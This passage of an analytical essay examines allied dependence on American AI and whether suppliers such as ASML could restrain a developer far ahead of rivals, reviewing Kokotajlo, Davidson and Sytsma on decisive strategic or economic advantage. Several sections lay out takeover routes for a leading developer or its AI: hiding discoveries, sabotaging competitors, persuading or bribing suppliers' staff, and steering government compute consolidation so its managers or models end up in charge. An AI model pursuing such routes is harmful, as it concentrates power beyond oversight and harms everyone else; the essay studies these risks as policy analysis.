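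The coalition would still have to buy chips from Nvidia, and Washington could forbid the sale. Nvidia might lobby against a ban, since it wants as many large buyers as possible. If that failed, Leicht suggests the coalition threaten to withhold things the American industry needs, such as ASML's lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips.

The coalition's threat to withhold memory and chipmaking machines looks weaker than it first appears, because South Korea, which makes most of the memory, might not join. Without it, the coalition would rely mainly on ASML. A ban on new ASML machines would take time to have an effect, since chipmakers would keep the ones they already have. It would also hurt Samsung and SK hynix, both based in South Korea, which the coalition hopes to recruit. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including light sources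 from California, which Washington could withhold in retaliation.

A cheaper choice would be a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the best. Leicht sees little point in one. If the US government keeps the best models at home, a follower's model will be too weak to make up for them, and if it lets companies keep selling abroad, importing is cheaper.

This leaves out the case in which a country usually has access but sometimes loses it. Suppose losing all American models for a year would cost a country €100 billion, and a domestic model could prevent 60% of the damage. If the model costs €5 billion a year, it is worth having when the chance of such a loss is above

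€5 billion ÷ €60 billion ≈ 8% a year

Other American models stayed available throughout the June shutdown, so a European follower no better than those would have added very little. A country could also keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve, which costs much less than developing a model. A follower is therefore useful mainly as insurance against a general cut-off of American models, which no ally has ever faced.

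Leicht doesn't expect governments to build the joint developer either, concluding that they won't stake $500 billion on what they still see as a speculative bet. Leicht advises allied countries to manage their dependence by signing access agreements, attracting American investment and making the American industry rely on them in return.

### Allies that moved closer to American suppliers

Several allied governments had already chosen to work with American AI companies. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, and Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in Britain by 2028. That month, the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run in German data centres.

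In December 2025, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led agreement on protecting the supply chain for AI. The signatories included Leicht's three doubtful members and one of the supposedly reliable ones.

South Korea has tried to reduce its need for American AI models by using American chips to build its own. In August 2025 its government chose five Korean teams to develop national models. Two months later Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and Korean companies.

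All these agreements came before the shutdown, so they don't show how allies responded to it. They do show that allies could fear dependence and still buy more from the United States. But siding with Washington hasn't guaranteed good treatment. The United States paused its technology agreement with Britain in December 2025 over a trade dispute, and British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

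No country, including the United States and China, can control every layer of AI, from chipmaking machines to finished models. American developers need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and China still can't make the most advanced chips in large numbers. People often cite this limit as a reason for other countries to accept dependence. However, the United States is unusual in controlling several layers at once, including the leading models, chip designers and cloud providers.

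An ally can have some influence if it supplies even one product that the American AI industry needs. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has its memory chip makers, which gives the US government a reason to treat both countries with some care. Canada and Britain have talented researchers, but researchers can move to California. The choice between dependence and self-reliance is much harder for a country without such a product, because it can't afford self-reliance and has little to bargain with.

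### Fear of the developer, of Washington or of losing access

Fear of Anthropic itself explains very little of this. Retailleau, Philippe and Carns complained that someone else could cut their countries off, and the order had hurt Anthropic too. A government that feared Anthropic's dominance could have switched to OpenAI or Google, but the critics called for domestic AI.

Fear of losing access was real, but it isn't by itself a reason to choose a domestic supplier. A hospital that worries about outages, shortages or a bankrupt developer can protect itself by using two American models. It needs a non-American one only if it expects a single decision in Washington to cut off both. The demand for domestic AI therefore suggests that governments were mainly worried about the US government, and the move away from American office software suggests the same.

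The American lead contributed to the reaction. Few politicians would have noticed Fable 5's disappearance if it had been an ordinary model, and Europe would worry less about a cut-off if it had equally good models of its own. But the lead belonged to the American industry as a whole. The EU's gigafactory plan kept growing while the lead passed from one American company to another, so the plan doesn't seem to be aimed at any one of them.

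Government purchases will be better evidence of whether allies are turning away from American AI than politicians' statements. A government that pays for a domestic model when a clearly better American one is available at the same price is giving up quality for independence. Most of the money so far has gone into computing centres, which is weaker evidence because European companies and researchers would want them even if they trusted the US government completely.

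## Could suppliers still restrain a developer far ahead of everyone else?

Suppliers could still charge high prices to a developer far ahead of everyone else, as long as another developer would soon catch up and the leader couldn't quickly replace what they sell. They would lose most of that power if the leader could use its AI to work around them, or could stop its closest rival from catching up. No developer has ever had such a lead, so the evidence comes from historical comparisons, informal arguments and a simulation.

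### The claim that coalitions will hold back a front-runner

Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are enough for "complete world domination". Many people doubted that a single AI project could gain one. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases their argument. They expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with steady progress spread across many projects. Other projects would always be only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions would offset its advantage.

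Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted the comparison with the Industrial Revolution but rejected the conclusion. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of

30 ÷ 10 = 3 years, or 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3 years

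might be enough to dominate everyone else. Technology companies sometimes do get that far ahead.

Kokotajlo thought a leader could keep such a lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everything others published. It would then know more than any competitor, even if the competitors together discovered more. Spies might not help the competitors much, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took another four years to build its first bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo expected a single AI project to leak much less than a whole economy. He put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

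Kokotajlo gave two replies to the point about coalitions. The first was that AI research is harder to pool than trade, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. The second was that a successful coalition would in effect be one project, which might itself dominate everyone else. Both replies concern rival developers that share their research, not suppliers. A company like ASML wouldn't need to share research with anyone to refuse to sell a machine.

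### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the leader has 300 ideas nobody else has, and its closest competitor discovers 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the competitor needs only

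300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 years

to catch up. But on Kokotajlo's own figures, a tenfold speed-up means that the leader needs a three-year lead to dominate. Its 300 ideas now give it a tenth of that, and it would need 3,000.

He compared the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. This applies if each project relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the gap in time shrinks sharply, as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The more widely AI progress is spread, the harder it is to stay far ahead.

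Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion completely. He still thought a company that made about 30% of the important progress at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably get far enough ahead. He also pointed out that small organisations sometimes gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government through lobbying, without fighting it. A government on the leader's side could presumably put pressure on a supplier that refused to sell to the leader, much as the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply it.

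### Could one company outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought took up the question again in August 2025. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, considers a leader that wins through economic growth and never attacks anyone. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If AI eventually makes output double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is

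2⁷ = 128 times larger.

A country that cut itself off from trade would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output and stop its technology from spreading. It would also lose access to suppliers such as ASML. Davidson imagines its output falling to a third of its previous level for a while, which a country might accept if its economy was about to start doubling every year or faster.

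A company would find it harder still. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital (its factories, machines and buildings), which Davidson values at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company had $1 trillion of capital and nine months before its competitors caught up. If its factories and robots could build copies of themselves every month, it would end up with

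$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

and own more than everyone else together. Davidson's estimate for the period just after the arrival of AGI was about one doubling a year. At that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He therefore thought it unlikely, but he later became less sure, because the company's AI might improve a great deal before competitors caught up, and it would have more time to develop better robots.

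### The argument about ASML

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in the comments under the post. They were discussing OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. Only OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Kokotajlo thought a single company with a six-month lead might outgrow the rest of the world. It would sell software and services, use the money to buy materials and labour, and build its own robots and factories. Once it had enough of them, it would no longer need anyone's money.

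Davidson replied that OpenBrain would still need other companies' knowledge and machines, and that those companies could demand a large share of the profits. ASML has a monopoly, so it could "wait 6 months and deal with the laggard instead". If OpenBrain had to share its gains with many such companies, they would grow along with it, and OpenBrain wouldn't outgrow the world.

Kokotajlo suggested several ways around ASML, and Davidson answered most of them.

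| What the leader might do | Davidson's view |
|---|---|
| Steal ASML's designs by hacking | Unlikely to work, since the important knowledge is on computers that aren't connected to the internet and in employees' heads |
| Outbid ASML for its own suppliers, then build the machines in under six months | Would take many months, because ASML's factories contain many years of its suppliers' output |
| Persuade, lobby or bribe ASML's staff and directors | More likely to work the better AI becomes at persuasion and strategy |
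| Buy ASML | Probably more efficient than trying to replace it |
| Sabotage competitors so that ASML has nobody else to wait for | Kokotajlo's strongest argument |

Kokotajlo accepted that ASML is one of the hardest companies to get around. He thought the suppliers of robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing were too numerous to act together. Davidson answered that many other parts of the chip supply chain have monopolies about as strong as TSMC's.

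The 13 years between ASML's first EUV tools and commercial chip production support Davidson on how long a replacement would take. To do the same in six months, OpenBrain would have to work

13 × 12 ÷ 6 = 26 times faster.

That overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a company that hired ASML's suppliers wouldn't start from nothing. But the optics and light sources would still have to be made and tested, and superintelligent planning may not speed up every step equally. Even so, a refusal by ASML would only slow the growth of OpenBrain's chip supply, because existing machines would keep running.

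The two also disagreed about whether being paid would protect a supplier. Davidson thought suppliers could use their money to buy advanced AI and other new technology. Kokotajlo expected OpenBrain to keep its best AI for itself and sell only weaker models. If he is right, a supplier should ask for shares or access to the best model as well as cash, although a company strong enough to turn down suppliers' money might also refuse to honor their shares.

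Davidson listed four points on which he thought the disagreement depended:

- how much AI can improve through better software alone, before progress runs out;
- how quickly robots and factories could multiply at that stage;
- how long OpenBrain would be the only company with superintelligence, which depends on the size of its lead and whether it dares to sabotage others;
- whether it could keep nearly all the gains from trading with other companies, which depends on how persuasive its AI is and how quickly it could rediscover what those companies know.

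Kokotajlo also said that a major point of disagreement was whether others would get similarly powerful AI before it was too late. He expected the leader to slow them down. For example, it might persuade the government to combine several companies' compute in one project to beat China, while making sure its own managers or models ended up in charge. Chip makers would then have one large buyer instead of several, which would weaken their bargaining position.

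### How waiting and replacement affect the bargain

A made-up example shows how much these points matter to a supplier. Suppose a leading developer and a supplier can together earn 10 a month for 24 months, or 240 in total. If the supplier refuses to deal, it earns nothing for the T months until a second developer is ready to buy, then 5 a month. The leader earns nothing for the R months it takes to replace the supplier, then 10 a month.

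With T = 6 and R = 12, the supplier could earn 18 × 5 = 90 without a deal, and the leader could earn 12 × 10 = 120. A deal is worth 240, which is 30 more than these two amounts combined. If they split the 30 equally, the supplier gets

90 + 15 = 105.

More generally, as long as a deal leaves them better off together, the supplier's share is 60 − 2.5T + 5R.

| Situation | T | R | Supplier's share of 240 |
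|---|---|---|---|
| Other buyers are ready now, and the supplier is irreplaceable | 0 | 24 | 180 |
| A second developer is six months behind | 6 | 12 | 105 |
| No second developer catches up in time | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| No second developer, and the leader replaces the supplier quickly | 24 | 3 | 15 |

The top row is closest to TSMC's position in 2026, since TSMC has several large customers and no AI developer could replace it within two years. The bottom row is roughly what Kokotajlo expects. With these numbers, a one-month change in the time needed to replace the supplier matters twice as much as a one-month change in when the second developer is ready. So a supplier should worry at least as much about the leader learning to make its product as about competing developers falling behind.

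The supplier sells in all four rows, so the leader pays more but isn't otherwise restrained. They would fail to agree if, for example, T = 6 and R = 3, because the supplier could earn 90 elsewhere and the leader 210 without it, for a total of 300, while together they could earn only 240. But the leader would lose only three months. A supplier that cares only about profit therefore refuses to sell when its refusal does the least harm. To restrain the leader, it would have to give up money, either because it fears being displaced or because a government orders it to.

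In the example, every month is equally valuable, which probably understates the supplier's bargaining power in a close race. A leader only six months ahead would lose half its lead in a three-month delay, so it might pay far more than half of the extra profit to avoid one.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

A newer paper, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), uses a simulation to study when a temporary lead in AGI turns into a lasting economic one. Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

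This differs from a decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer country may still be unable to dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point to Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it.

The model has a leading economy and a following one. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and their hardware (h), which together with ordinary capital determine the gap in income (y). Leaving out the leader's initial head start, the gaps change each year by

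quality: a × x + β × z

use: b × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h, if positive)

hardware: c × h + μ × y

The numbers a, b and c measure how each gap changes by itself. If a is negative, for example, the follower gradually copies the leader's technology. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, which people often call an intelligence explosion. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI more widely improves it (β), better AI gets used more (ρ), a lack of hardware holds back use (τ), and a richer economy buys more hardware (μ).

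A lead can grow even when a and b are both negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when β × ρ is greater than a × b. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, a and b are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9, so

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

and the gap widens although the follower is quickly copying everything the leader does.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen parameter values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The economies converged in about a fifth of the simulations. In just over half (2,024), the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower.

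These shares are not estimates of how likely such an outcome is. Sytsma chose a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about

0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%

of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. They produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme gaps. Of the remaining 1,500 or so simulations, only 82 ended that way, which is about 5%. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI really does speed up its own improvement that strongly, and the model can't settle that.

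### What happens when the follower intervenes late

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene with one of two policies once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on supplies and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to discourage other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

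| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even when denial failed, it often delayed the hundredfold gap. Strong denial delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one.

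Denial works better partly because it disrupts more of the connections, including the one from income to hardware. Suppliers would have influence here because a leader that can't buy chips can't turn its wealth into more computing power. In an intelligence explosion, however, the gap grows mainly because the AI improves itself, and denial mostly slows what comes afterwards.

The model's assumptions also limit how much denial can achieve. Medium denial lowers a by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while a can be as high as 0.50. If a is 0.30, strong denial only reduces it to 0.24, so the technology gap still grows by itself. Cutting off chips completely might have a much larger effect, particularly if the leader's research needed a lot of computing power. The low success rates are therefore good evidence about moderate restrictions but weaker evidence about a total embargo.

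Acting early helped most in simulations with an intelligence explosion. There, strong denial prevented about 25% of the hundredfold gaps when it began early but 11.5% when it began at a fivefold gap, and its success fell quickly as the starting gap grew. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, which seems right for an intelligence explosion but doubtful without one. In simulations without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented three times as many extreme outcomes as weak denial. These figures come from only about 80 simulations.

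Sytsma's model covers two economies, so it offers little evidence about individual companies. Sytsma assumes competitive markets, which rules out a monopoly supplier like ASML, and treats all hardware as one quantity that money can buy. The model has no alliances, and only capital flows between the two economies. The follower in the model also loses nothing by intervening, whereas a supplier that stops selling loses its customer. A real supplier might therefore have more power than the model implies, but less reason to use it.

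### Acting before the danger is clear

A supplier has the most power over a developer early on, when other developers are close behind and the leader can't replace the supplier. But that is also when it is hardest to know whether the lead will last. Sytsma warns that anyone who waits for proof may be too late to do much. Acting at the first sign of a lead, though, will often mean acting against a company that was never going to dominate.

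The withdrawal condition can show how awkward this is. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a supplier would lose 400 if the leader eventually displaced it and 30 in profit if it withdrew.

| When the supplier withdraws | Chance that the leader will displace it | Share of that risk that withdrawing removes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 50% | 20 |
| Midway | 30% | 30% | 36 |
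| Late | 50% | 10% | 20 |

Withdrawing is worthwhile for the supplier only midway, when the expected gain of 0.3 × 0.3 × 400 = 36 exceeds the loss of 30. Before then, the danger is too unlikely, and afterward the supplier can't do enough about it. A real supplier wouldn't know these percentages, so it could easily miss the right time. It also loses power as the leader grows, which gives it a reason to act early, but only if it can see the change coming.

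Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that false alarms would be common. A supplier that had cut back its supply to OpenAI in the summer of 2025 to keep it from dominating AI would have lost a huge customer needlessly, because Google's models overtook OpenAI's that autumn.

A dangerous lead might also be hard to see. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies at some point ceasing to share their best discoveries and using them only internally. Customers would notice little, but a cloud provider might notice more because it can see how much computing power a developer uses. If a developer's use kept rising sharply while its products barely improved, that would be a useful warning, though the developer could simply be having trouble with its research.

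Keeping a second developer well supplied is a cheaper early step for a supplier than withdrawing from the leader. It would shorten the supplier's wait for another buyer if it later withdrew, and it costs little if the leader's advantage disappears.

Another easy precaution is to keep the right to leave a contract. SpaceX has kept that right in its deal with Anthropic, but Google and Amazon are committed into the 2030s. If Anthropic pulled far ahead in 2028, those two could refuse to sell it more, but they would still have to supply what they had already promised.
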